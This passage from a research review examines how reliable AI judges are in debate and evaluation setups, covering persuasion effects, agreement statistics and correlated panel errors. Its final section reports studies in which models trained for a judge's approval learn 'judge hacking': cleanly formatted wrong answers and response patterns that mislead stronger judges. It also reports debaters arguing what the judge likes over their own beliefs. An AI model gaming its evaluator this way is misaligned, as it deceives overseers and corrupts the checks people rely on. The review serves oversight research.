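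*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compares the effects of plain and deliberately persuasive explanations on judges. Fourteen judges decided whether to accept proposed answers, with or without an explanation attached. A plain but plausible explanation lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and a deliberately persuasive one lowered it by 12.5. Judges called some wrong answers "definitely incorrect" when they saw no explanation. The same judges accepted 36% to 39% of those answers when a plausible explanation was attached, but only 10% when the added text gave no support for the answer.

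These two studies don't necessarily conflict. The first added persuasive language to a solution, while the second compared a persuasive explanation with a plain one. Judges may respond to almost any text that seems to support an answer, whatever its tone. If so, removing emotional or boastful language from debates would not protect the judge, because a debater can still defend a wrong answer calmly and plausibly. An opponent who disputed the explanation might protect the judge, but the judges in the second study didn't hear from one.

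A confident wrong claim can also override correct reasoning. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) gave five models 500 grade-school math problems with a confident hint that pointed to a wrong answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 8.8 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 4 points, from 99.4%. The models frequently worked out the right answer and then replaced it with the hinted one. They were solving problems rather than judging debates, but a judge who has worked out the answer and then hears a confident debater is in a similar position.

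Having several judges debate the verdict may make them more biased. *On Bias Amplification and Resistance in Multi-Agent Based LLM-as-Judge* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied four biases, including position and length bias, and found that debate among judge models sharply amplified bias.

### Better advocates and better points

Suttle and Lillis also measured how much verdicts depended on which model had written the arguments. Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen party, so it should win about half its cases if the judge ignores the quality of advocacy. For two advocates that win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* cases against each other, the judge's persuadability is

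|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

This measure is 0 if the two advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one wins every case. Averaged across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and about 70% of cases, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of cases.

A low persuadability score can mean that the judge relies on its own analysis, or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. To distinguish these, the researchers had each judge decide a case without arguments, then showed it only an argument for the party it had ruled against. GPT-5-nano, which had one of the lowest scores, changed its verdict 82% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict only 7% of the time. Since one argument easily persuaded GPT-5-nano, it probably scored low with two because it couldn't tell which was better.

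The stronger advocates could have been winning through better points or better presentation. To find out which, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments made in the real case. If weaker advocates had been losing because they missed important points, the summary should have helped them catch up. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount.

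In another test, a model argued against a copy of itself, and only one of the two had the summary. The one with the summary won between 51% and 68% of the time in all eight combinations of advocate and judge. Better points therefore helped a little, but stronger advocates kept most of their advantage. A stronger model may also reason better from the same points, so the remaining advantage isn't necessarily one of style.

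### Winning and quality when there is no true answer

The divided appeal courts left no agreed answer to mark the verdicts against, so these results don't show whether better advocacy led to better decisions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, which Carro, Mester and colleagues published in October 2025, has the same limitation. It concerns moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. The experiment had four steps:

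1. The researchers asked four models for their views on 300 questions, repeating and rewording each one. They kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.
2. Before each sequential debate, they described the judge to one debater as someone likely to disagree with its belief, then let it choose a side. Its opponent had to defend the other side. In simultaneous debates, each model argued both sides.
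3. The models debated for three rounds, with about 200 words per turn.
4. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the right position. It did not play the character that the debaters had heard about, and its instructions were to be objective.

Debaters tended to choose the side they expected the judge to like over the side they believed. In sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six model pairings. Carro and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the judge. But the second speaker also had a real advantage, because it could answer the first speaker's latest argument and its own last argument went unanswered.

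Some of the second speaker's wins could also come from having the more popular position. In this design, the first speaker always chose its side, and it tended to choose the one it didn't believe. That left the second speaker with the side the first speaker did believe, which the real judge may have preferred too.

In simultaneous debates, which avoid both problems, all four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended what they believed. Consultants were also more persuasive when they did so. Carro and colleagues think this supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

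However, the judge's own opinions could produce the same result. When different models debated the same question simultaneously, Haiku chose the same position 84.5% of the time on average. If Haiku shares most of the debaters' beliefs, a model that defends its own belief is usually also defending Haiku's, and could win without arguing any better. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's beliefs probably played a substantial role. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) similarly found that, on questions that divide people, debate judges tended to keep their initial position regardless of which models were debating.

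Carro and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare two arguments by the same debater on the same question, one for the debater's belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat was more likely to rate the argument against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Debaters won more often when arguing for their beliefs, even though GPT-5-chat tended to rate those arguments lower.

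Carro and colleagues suggest that debaters put more effort into arguing against their own beliefs, which leads to more elaborate arguments that seem better. The two judges may also have had different standards. Haiku read whole debates and chose a position, while GPT-5-chat read single arguments out of context and rated their qualities. A high win rate therefore doesn't guarantee a high quality rating, but the results don't show which of the two is closer to the truth. To find out whether belief improves advocacy, researchers could first ask Haiku for its own opinion, then check whether debaters still do better arguing for their own beliefs when Haiku doesn't share them.

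The experiment also cannot measure accuracy, because its questions have no known answers. Even if Haiku had sided with the better-rated arguments every time, the results on a moral dilemma would not show whether it had found the right answer or had fallen for the more elaborate case. Comparing its verdicts with majority opinion would measure only its agreement with people.

### Scoring arguments to find the answer

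A rubric, or list of scoring criteria, is one way to make a judge concentrate on the argument. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) recommends that the judge write its rubric once per question, before comparing any answers, which made judges' preferences much more consistent. But a judge that applies the same criteria consistently can still give the best score to an argument for the wrong answer. When Radharapu and colleagues replaced full responses with a single word such as "Yes" or "Agree", GPT-4o gave them very low scores, apparently because there was little to assess. Such a judge would give a correct answer a low score if it came without a good argument.

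Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, tested whether quality scores lead to correct answers. In their November 2026 study, three, five or seven models discussed each question, and each model could propose any answer. If they all agreed after one round, that answer was final. Otherwise GPT-5-mini gave each model's argument 0 to 5 points on each of eight criteria:

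- factual grounding
- logical structure
- quality of evidence
- clarity
- relevance of the premises
- sufficiency of the premises
- handling of counterarguments
- specificity

The answer whose supporters had the highest average score led the round. The models then revised their arguments, and GPT-5-mini scored them again. An answer won if it led both rounds. Otherwise, a majority vote decided. The table compares this method with majority voting alone, using three debaters, on exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) and yes-or-no questions about contracts (CUAD). Each set had 100 questions, and the figures are averages over five runs.

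| Debaters | Exam questions, majority vote | Exam questions, scored arguments | Contracts, majority vote | Contracts, scored arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 60.4% | 67.2% | 64.4% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 72.6% | 67.2% | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2% | 74.6% | 71.0% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.2% | 91.2% | 80.6% | 80.2% |

Only Phi-4's gain on exam questions is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Bilgin and colleagues conclude that the judge could identify the arguments that best supported the correct answer. But the judge, GPT-5-mini, answered 90.8% of the exam questions correctly on its own, compared with 55.0% for Phi-4, so it may have recognized the right answers and scored their supporters higher. Following the rubric could also lead it to do this, because the top score for factual grounding requires facts that are "verifiable and accurate", and a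 judge can only assess that if it knows or can check the facts.

The contract results fit this explanation. GPT-5-mini scored 83.4% on these questions when given the relevant passages. The published instructions for scoring arguments include the debaters' discussion but not those passages, and scoring barely helped Phi-4. However, GPT-5-mini answered far more of the exam questions correctly than Llama or Qwen, and scoring their arguments hardly improved on majority voting. Its influence was limited because it could choose only among the answers the debaters proposed and could not change the result when they all agreed.

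Quality scores might still help when the judge doesn't know the answer, but this experiment can't show whether they do. A useful comparison would have the same judge choose among the proposed answers without reading the arguments. Asking GPT-5-mini directly would have been a much better way to get correct exam answers than having it score Phi-4's arguments.

Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026), in *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, found more consistent gains from adding a judge. In two-round debates about contracts, adding a judge improved accuracy over the advocates alone in all three set-ups that used the same model throughout. The judge in these set-ups is unlikely to have known much more than the advocates. But the gain could come from giving the model another attempt at the question rather than from its assessment of the arguments. Johnson and colleagues also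 warn that models can write fluent legal analysis while misapplying the rules, and that non-specialists may find such errors persuasive.

### How a good argument can reach a false conclusion

Selective evidence can make a false conclusion look well supported. For example, a dishonest consultant can quote accurately but leave out the decisive passage. A reader can't detect the omission from the argument alone, so the argument may get full marks under a rubric that rewards specific, relevant evidence.

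A single false premise can do the same, as the swapped names in the harbor log did for the *Odile* in the ferry example. Adding up scores makes this problem worse, because strengths elsewhere can offset a fatal error. Under the eight-criterion rubric, an argument that scores 5 on seven criteria and 0 for factual grounding gets 35 out of 40, while a sound argument that scores 4 on every criterion gets only 32.

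Longer arguments also have more steps where an error can go unnoticed. If an argument has ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A reader who checked only a few steps would probably find nothing wrong. If the conclusion depends on all ten, the judge has to find the weakest step, which an overall impression of quality won't reveal.

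Argument quality is good evidence of which side is correct when false answers are harder to argue well than true ones. If the correct side has the better argument in 70% of debates, a judge who always follows the better argument will be right 70% of the time. The correct side should have the better argument more often when debaters can supply evidence their opponents left out and when the judge can verify claims.

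Argument quality is also a better guide to which side is correct when the debaters are equally skilled, because a difference in quality is then more likely to come from the positions they are defending. In the legal cases, the difference often came from the advocates, since GPT-5.1 tended to beat GPT-4o whichever party it represented. Quality would also become a worse guide if training taught debaters to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

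Checking only an argument's internal logic can catch some errors. Chang and Geng had GPT-4o review the math solutions that models had written after seeing the misleading hints. GPT-4o did not have the correct answers and assessed only whether the steps supported the conclusion. After the models revised their solutions, Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 90.2% to 96.6%, slightly above the 96.2% it had scored without hints. These errors were unusually easy to catch this way, because a model that works out one answer and then gives another visibly contradicts itself. The argument from the swapped harbor log contains no contradiction, so it would pass the same review.

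## What it shows when a judge agrees with analysts or with other judges

When nobody knows the true answer to a debate, researchers can still check whether the judge agrees with other judges or with analysts, who are people or models that read the same arguments independently. Agreement is reassuring only if the other readers are unlikely to make the judge's mistakes. In the ferry example, analysts who trusted the harbor log would agree with a judge who wrongly picked the *Odile*.

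### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose the judge picks the correct side with probability *a* and an analyst does so with probability *b*. On a two-sided question, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If both are right with probability *x*, then both are wrong with probability 1 − *a* − *b* + *x*, so

agreement = 1 − *a* − *b* + 2*x*

The value of *x* depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. It is at most the smaller of *a* and *b*, and at least the larger of *a* + *b* − 1 and 0. Agreement can therefore be anywhere from |*a* + *b* − 1| to 1 − |*a* − *b*|.

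If a judge and an analyst are each right 80% of the time, they may agree on anywhere from 60% to 100% of debates. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of debates and both are wrong in 4%, so they agree in 68%, and 94% of their agreed verdicts are correct. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every debate, but only 80% of the agreed verdicts are correct, which is no better than the judge alone.

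The share of agreed verdicts that are correct is

*x* / agreement = ½ + (*a* + *b* − 1) / (2 × agreement)

If two readers' accuracies stay fixed and average above 50%, the verdicts they agree on become less reliable as they agree more often, because each extra debate that both get right comes with an extra debate that both get wrong. High agreement can still be a good sign, since two very accurate readers will also agree often. But two less accurate readers who make the same mistakes can agree just as often, so the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

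Agreement is more useful when researchers know how accurate the analyst is, because the judge's accuracy can differ from the analyst's by no more than how often the two disagree. Suppose the judge agrees with an analyst on 90% of debates. If the analyst is right 95% of the time, the judge must be right between 85% and 95% of the time. If the analyst is right only 60% of the time, the judge must be right between 50% and 70% of the time.

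### Cohen's kappa

Two judges who guess will agree on about half of all two-sided questions, so researchers often correct agreement for chance. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each reader chose at random but kept their own rate of choosing each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If both readers choose each side half the time, *p*ₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 2*p*ₒ − 1.

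Kappa depends only on the two readers' verdicts, so it can't show whether they agree on right answers or on wrong ones. A different correction, called error consistency, can show this. As Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, it replaces *p*ₑ with the agreement that two readers with known accuracies *a* and *b* would reach if their errors were independent, which is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The table applies both measures to two readers who are each right 80% of the time.

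| Agreement | Both right | Both wrong | Agreed verdicts that are correct | Cohen's kappa | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| 68% | 64% | 4% | 94% | 0.36 | 0 |
| 80% | 70% | 10% | 87.5% | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| 100% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1 | 1 |

Kappa is highest in the last row, where the agreed verdicts are least reliable. Error consistency identifies the problem, but researchers can calculate it only if they know how accurate both readers are, which usually requires the true answers.

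The best evidence on what agreement means for debate would be judge verdicts, analyst verdicts and true answers for the same debates. A search found no study that reports all three, although one may exist. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to people and to models, but don't report how often the two groups reached the same verdict.

The COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues comes close, although its humans were judges themselves and had not analyzed the arguments separately. After debates, humans and GPT-4o without a persona were each right about 70% of the time. They gave the same verdict in 67.9% of cases, compared with the 58% expected if their errors were independent. If these figures cover the same claims, about 79% of the agreed verdicts were correct, rather than the expected 84%. Agreement with GPT-4o would then have been useful evidence that a human verdict was right, but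 weaker evidence than if their errors had been independent.

### How closely model judges match human raters

Researchers more often ask whether model judges agree with people about the quality of an argument. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compares model and human ratings of 631 opening speeches, averaging about 614 words, on 76 debate topics. Human expert debaters gave 152 of them. Six automated methods produced the rest, including GPT-2 and IBM's Project Debater, a system that competed against human debaters. Fifteen annotators had rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its topic. The researchers gave 23 models nearly the same instructions as the annotators.

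The researchers compared models with individual annotators by taking pairs of annotators who had both rated at least 50 of the same speeches, replacing one member of each pair with a model, and recalculating kappa. Some models agreed with the remaining annotator as well as another human did, and Qwen-2.5-72B agreed more. The researchers also compared each model's ranking of the speeches with the average human ratings. Models with at least 7 billion parameters generally did better on both tests than smaller ones, although OpenAI's o3, a much more advanced model, did relatively poorly.

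The stronger models ranked speeches in a similar order to people, but they gave lower scores overall and distinguished more sharply between good and bad speeches. Qwen-2.5-72B and the human annotators both gave the human experts' speeches an average of about 4, but Qwen gave GPT-2's speeches an average of about 1.5, almost two points lower than the annotators did.

The best judge also depended on the measure of agreement. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, but its ranking of the speeches was less like the average human ranking. Sternlicht and colleagues found that kappa tended to favor models that used each score about as often as people did, even if those models ranked the speeches less well.

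Five of the best judges then rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts. No people rated the new speeches, so the higher ratings could reflect a real difference in quality or a preference the models share. GPT-4.1's speeches had clear paragraphs and a tidy structure, while the human speeches were transcripts of recordings.

These ratings measure only the quality of a speech, since topics such as whether to ban anonymous posts have no agreed correct answer. All the speeches were opening speeches, so the results also don't show how well models judge rebuttals.

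Models may agree with each other more than they agree with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several models on 5,003 judgments, ranging from checking points in chemistry answers to grading learners' essays. On all seven sets of judgments that mostly used graded scales, the models agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For the essays, the average kappa in one group of four models was 0.38 between pairs of models and 0.18 between a model and the human labels.

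Jev and Perplexity's Decider are classifiers that return probabilities and write no reasoning, while the other judges reason before they answer. The two kinds of judge still made many of the same errors. On the items where Jev was most confident in a wrong answer, 96.0% of the reasoning judges' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Errors here are differences from the human labels, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy labels or a shared tendency to give low scores could explain why the models agreed more with each other.

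### Panels that vote or discuss

A panel of judges should be more accurate than a single judge if its members make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested this in their October 2026 study, partly because theorists had proposed juries as a defense against debaters who exploit a judge's errors.

The researchers compared voting with discussion. In the human discussions, two to four people read a debate separately, gave their verdicts, and then talked for 3 to 10 minutes in a chat room with a neutral coordinator. In a mixed version, one person discussed the debate with two models that had opposite assigned beliefs. The researchers formed the 72 voting panels afterward, each from three people who had judged the same debate, including people from the discussion experiments. They then combined the verdicts the panel members had given before any discussion. Weighted voting gave more weight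 to the more confident judges.

| Human protocol | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | no discussion |
| Weighted vote, groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | no discussion |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The voting rows show the accuracy of group decisions, and the discussion rows show the accuracy of individuals. Only the two gains under voting are statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each). Discussion made people more confident but did not significantly change accuracy in either version. In the human groups, average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100 while accuracy stayed almost the same.

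The large gains under voting don't mean that people in groups learned more from the debate. Among the 216 people in the voting groups, individual accuracy rose by 13.0 points. If three people vote independently and each is right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

Near 50%, the group's expected accuracy under majority voting rises about one and a half times as fast as its members' accuracy, so a 13-point individual gain should become a group gain of about 19.5 points. The actual group gain was 19.4 points. Part of it came from a lower starting point, because voting makes a group less accurate than its members when they are usually wrong.

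The results don't show that voting works better than discussion for people. The significance tests compare verdicts before and after the debate, not voting with discussion, and majority voting ended at 62.5%, almost the same as individuals after discussion among people.

For the model experiments, the researchers used uniform panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and diverse panels that drew on five models, with a different demographic persona for each judge. As in the single-judge experiments, they assigned each judge a true or false general belief. Judges with true beliefs outnumbered those with false beliefs by one in half the panels and were outnumbered by one in the rest.

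| Model panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | no discussion |
| Three copies, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | no discussion |
| Three copies, discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Three copies, discussion until consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | no discussion |
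| Seven copies, weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | no discussion |
| Seven copies, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three diverse judges, discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven diverse judges, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Most of these averages are close to 50% because of how the researchers composed the panels. After the debate, a majority vote of three copies was right 95.5% of the time when the researchers had given most of them a true belief, and 12.1% of the time when they had given most of them a false one. The vote mainly reproduced the majority's assigned belief.

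The gains from voting in the three-judge panels were not significant. Weighted voting had significantly higher final accuracy than discussion without a consensus requirement (p = 0.019), but majority voting did not (p = 0.12). Panels that had to reach consensus did significantly worse than panels using any of the other three methods. Their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% after discussion (p = 0.022), but the researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that never reached consensus as wrong, which could account for most of the drop.

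Using seven judges instead of three did not significantly change final accuracy with any method. Discussion significantly raised accuracy only in the diverse panels of seven (p = 0.006), and about half of that gain was recovery of accuracy they had lost during the debate. The gain was significantly larger than the change in uniform panels of seven (p < 0.001). With three judges, the difference between diverse and uniform panels was in the same direction but not significant.

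### When minority judges give way

In the uniform panels, discussion drew judges toward the majority. When three copies discussed a debate without having to reach consensus, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When they had to reach consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Both differences are significant (p < 0.001).

Pressure from the majority would do little harm if it mostly changed wrong answers. The table shows how often a minority judge who believed the correct answer abandoned it, and how often one who believed a wrong answer switched to the correct one.

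| Panel | Abandoned the correct answer | Adopted the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, correct minorities switched to the majority's answer more often than wrong minorities did, even though the correct minorities had been more confident before the discussion. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may have been more persuasive, or that judges with false beliefs may have held them more firmly. The evidence for either explanation is weak, because the difference was not significant in the three-judge panels they tested.

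In diverse panels, wrong minorities gave way more often than correct ones. The difference from uniform panels was significant with seven judges (p < 0.001) but not with three (p = 0.21). This is encouraging, but the diverse panels differed in both their models and their personas, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Some of the models in the diverse panels may have been more likely to drop a false belief anyway. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had dropped false beliefs more often than Claude when each judged alone. The researchers also didn't test voting in diverse panels, so the benefit may not have required discussion.

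Agreement that models express during a discussion is weaker evidence still, because it depends on the tone of the conversation. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions. When told to be friendly, the models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies, depending on the group, compared with 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet they ended with the answer they started with in more than 90% of comparisons. Verdicts that judges give separately, before they talk, are therefore a better measure of whether they agree.

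### Why more judges may add little

The usual argument for large panels comes from the Condorcet jury theorem. If every judge is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches 100% as the panel grows. When judges share errors, the panel contains less information than its size suggests. A common way to measure this is the effective number of votes:

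effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. The result is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much from question to question as the panel's does. The panel is worth *k* independent votes if *ρ* is 0, but only one if *ρ* is 1.

Three studies from 2026 measured these correlations. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions from each of four test sets. In two sets, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In the third they chose between two hypotheses, and in the fourth they chose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for products sold online, combined 21 judge set-ups that differed in model and prompt. Yang and colleagues built panels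 by sampling the same model several times. The table gives the correlations from each study. For the repeated samples, effective votes are calculated for a panel of five.

| Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models comparing sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, nine models choosing the better response | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 set-ups | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Yang and colleagues, five samples of a MiniMax model | 0.66 to 0.71 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
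| Yang and colleagues, five samples of a Qwen3 model | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.0 |

With a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would amount to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes, and five judges already provide about 2.0. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit when they chose panels from a pool of ten models to score summaries and answers. Panels of about five to eight judges matched human scores best, and larger panels did slightly worse.

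In Kohli's main test, the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On the other three test sets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped.

However, a developer cannot find out which judge is best without known answers, and in that case a panel can be a sensible choice. In *SynthAVE*, the panel beat every individual judge even though it had only 2.6 effective votes. A majority vote is more likely to help when the judges are about equally accurate, because otherwise the less accurate judges can outvote the best one.

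All nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer on 319 questions, and they were right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. Agreement was still informative, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the other questions. A developer could use disagreement to choose which verdicts to check first, but shouldn't assume that unanimous verdicts need no checking.

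Some of these shared errors may not be real errors, because Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct on every set except the one where models chose the better of two responses, and people often disagreed. But the pattern persisted on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, with 2.7 effective votes. It was just as strong on the set about responses, which had fixed answers.

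Choosing judges from different developers doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, with about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. The highest correlation for any pair, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

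Shared errors may also become more common as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two difficult sets of multiple-choice questions, using a version of error consistency that also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. They grouped models by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for their higher accuracy. The models all date from early 2025 or earlier, but the 2026 studies suggest that errors remain strongly correlated.

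Goel and colleagues also found that judges favor models that resemble them. Nine judges used their own knowledge to decide whether 39 models had answered questions correctly. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). For every judge, similarity predicted higher marks even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They did not show that similarity causes the higher marks, but a judge that shares a model's misconception has little reason to reject its answer. In a debate, a judge could likewise side with the debater defending the wrong answer because they share a false belief, and a second judge with that belief would agree with the verdict.

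Finding judges whose errors are less similar would therefore help more than adding judges. Kohli calculates that lowering the correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise the effective votes of nine judges from 2.2 to 3.5, which is more than any number of judges could provide at the present correlation. Human analysts may help, since Kohli estimates that ten people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three sets with answers from 100 people per question. That estimate assumes that people's mistakes are related only through the difficulty of the question, so it would be too high for analysts who had all read the same persuasive argument for the wrong side.

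## What happens when debaters are trained to win the judge's approval

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most of the debaters in the experiments above had never learned from a judge's verdicts. When a debater is rewarded for winning those verdicts, a mistake by the judge that once affected a few debates can spread to nearly all of them, because training makes the debater more likely to repeat whatever the judge accepted.

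### How training uses the verdict

A typical training loop has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. The judge accepts, rejects or scores each one.
3. An algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.
4. The adjusted model answers new questions, and the cycle repeats.

The judge usually stays the same during training. Its random errors mostly cancel out over many answers, but a consistent error rewards the model every time. Suppose a model solves 60% of its problems, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If each accepted answer gets a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61. If the judge also accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase, an answer with that phrase gets 1 whether it is right or wrong. The phrase may be so rare before training that it doesn't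 visibly affect the judge's accuracy, but training will reinforce it whenever it appears.

Judge hacking means learning to win by exploiting the judge's errors. Carro and colleagues apply the term to AI systems that exploit people's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases. They cite theoretical work showing that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

Training studies measure both the judge's accuracy and the proposer's accuracy, which is the share of the proposer's answers that are right. Kenton and colleagues, describing their 2026 study, explain that the proposer's accuracy matters most because users will see only the proposer's first answer.

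The judge's accuracy and the proposer's accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose half of the proposer's answers are right, and the judge accepts 10% of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones. The judge is only 54.5% accurate, but right answers are rewarded ten times as often as wrong ones, so the proposer can keep improving.

Earlier experiments, such as the self-play training by Arnesen and colleagues and the tests of untrained critics by Elasky and colleagues, measured only the judge's accuracy.

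### Training without an opponent

The simplest case has no critic. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026), Zhou had the small model Qwen3-4B write four answers to each of 128 grade-school math questions and then judge its own answers. Zhou paired an answer the model accepted with one it rejected for the same question, and trained the model to be more likely to write the accepted one. Zhou used the correct answers only as a "hidden anchor", a check that played no part in judging or training.

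After two rounds of training the model to win the judge's approval, the judge accepted 94% of its answers to 1,319 new questions, up from 72%. About 20% of the answers were right both before and after training. When Zhou rewarded right answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge became no more lenient, so rewarding the judge's approval caused the rise in acceptance.

The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterward. After training, the wrong answers were shorter on average, with a clean layout and faulty arithmetic. Judges from other developers, which were not used in training, also accepted more wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B's false positive rate rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma-3-12B's from 76% to 92%.

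How far a judge can overestimate a model depends on how often the model is wrong. If *a* is the model's accuracy, *t* is the share of right answers the judge accepts and *f* is the share of wrong answers it accepts, then

pass rate = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Since *t* and *f* cannot exceed 1, the pass rate can exceed the true accuracy, *a*, by at most 1 − *a*. At 20% accuracy the limit is 80 points, and the gap reached 73.5 in Zhou's main experiment, where Zhou had deliberately weakened the model by turning off its reasoning. When the model could reason step by step, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap reached only 8.6 points.

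The judge also had little room to reason. Its instructions told it to solve the problem independently, but it had to return two scores and an explanation within 256 tokens (roughly 200 words), and the instructions listed the scores first. The experiment is good evidence that a judge with so little room to reason is easy to hack, but weaker evidence about a judge that works through each problem.

Training still raised the share of wrong answers accepted when Zhou used a panel of three hurried judges, each from a different model family, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three agreed. The panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterward. When Zhou used the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward, the share rose from 41% to 73% on a smaller set of questions. Training against a panel steers a model toward the errors that the judges share. A fourth judge, which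 played no part in the reward, also went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning protects a judge from models trained to win its approval. They used general requests, which often have no single correct answer, and treated the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard. They trained small Qwen3 judges to imitate those scores, either directly or after reasoning, and then used the judges' scores as rewards to train other models.

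When the judges did not reason, the scores they gave kept rising while the scores gpt-oss-120b gave eventually fell. When the judges did reason, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose too, but the trained models earned them with a response pattern that misled gpt-oss-120b rather than by fulfilling the requests. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. Reasoning made the judges harder to exploit in simple ways, but training eventually found an exploit that also worked on much stronger judges.

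### Making the judge answer first

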